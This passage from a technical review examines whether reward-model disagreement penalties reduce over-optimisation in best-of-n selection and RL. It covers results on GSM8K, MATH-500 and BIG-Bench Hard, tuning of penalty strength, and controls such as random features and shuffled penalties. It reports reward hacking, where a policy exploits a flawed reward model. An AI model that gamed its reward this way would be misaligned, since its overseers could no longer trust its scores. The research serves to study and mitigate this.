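The table shows the percentage of correct answers, first at the best value of n and then at n = 512. The policy was a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

| Basis for selection | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
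| Reward and penalty | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |
| Penalty only | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty nearly eliminated over-optimisation and raised the best accuracy, so it removed more bad answers than good ones. But on the two harder test sets, ignoring the reward and choosing the most typical answer worked best. Yu and colleagues explain that this was safer because the reward model had become misleading on those problems.

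The penalty may also have worked partly as a format check, since typical answers follow the required format. In one of the paper's examples, the answer that the reward model scored highest didn't follow the format, and the penalty moved it almost to the bottom of 1,000 candidates. But if the policy solves a problem only once in a hundred attempts, the correct answer could be atypical, and the penalty could do harm.

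*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative training on a fixed dataset can increase reward hacking when the policy later trains on its own new responses. In that study, conservative training means keeping the policy closer to the starting model rather than penalising disagreement, so the result doesn't apply directly to disagreement penalties. But it does contradict the assumption that staying closer to the starting model always makes later training safer.

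Choosing the penalty's strength is also difficult, because developers have to tune it against something they trust more than the reward model. Coste and colleagues found that a wide range of λ worked, but they had a gold model to check this with. Yu and colleagues, who used answer keys, got their best results on GSM8K by giving the penalty 60 to 80% of the total weight. On the harder sets, a weight of 100% beat the combination they tested. The right strength thus depends on how unreliable the reward is on the prompts being used, and measuring that requires verified answers or human labels.

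### Does the benefit come from knowing where the errors are?

A better policy does not by itself show that the uncertainty estimates were good. An ensemble with a penalty could beat a single reward model just because averaging cancels some errors, or because the penalty weakens optimisation. *RewardUQ* notes that most earlier studies used a single method of estimating uncertainty and focused on its results in applications.

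Comparing the penalty with a plain average of the same reward models separates its effect from that of averaging. In the best-of-n experiments of Coste and colleagues, the penalty added little beyond averaging, and Eisenstein and colleagues found no consistent benefit on human data. In the maths experiment by Afrin and Shihab, the average picked a correct answer on 12 of the 120 test problems, while the penalty and the worst-member rule each picked one on 13. The best evidence for the penalty is the gain of seven or eight points in reinforcement learning with synthetic labels.

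Weaker optimisation doesn't fully explain that study's gains over a single reward model. A stronger KL penalty also weakens optimisation, but when it was strong enough to stop the single model's over-optimisation, it greatly reduced quality. But disagreement penalties and KL penalties can partly replace each other. With noisy labels and 44-million-parameter reward models, the average worked best with a KL weight of 0.1, and the cautious rules worked best with 0.01. The KL weight therefore has to be tuned separately for each rule to compare them fairly.

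Yu and colleagues ran a more direct control by replacing the reward model's features with those of a random network. The penalty still targeted unusual answers but no longer depended on what the reward model had learned. At n = 512, accuracy on GSM8K was 71.2% with the reward alone. Giving the penalty 80% of the total weight raised accuracy to 74.9% with random features and 81.0% with the reward model's own. Random features also did not raise the best accuracy at any n. The improvement therefore depended partly on using the reward model's features, but this control can't show whether they helped by identifying the reward model's errors or by favouring well-formatted answers.

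For an ensemble, the equivalent control would be to shuffle the disagreement values among the responses to each prompt. The penalties would stay the same size but would no longer be matched to the responses that produced them. If the shuffled version prevented over-optimisation equally well, the benefit could not have come from identifying which scores were wrong.
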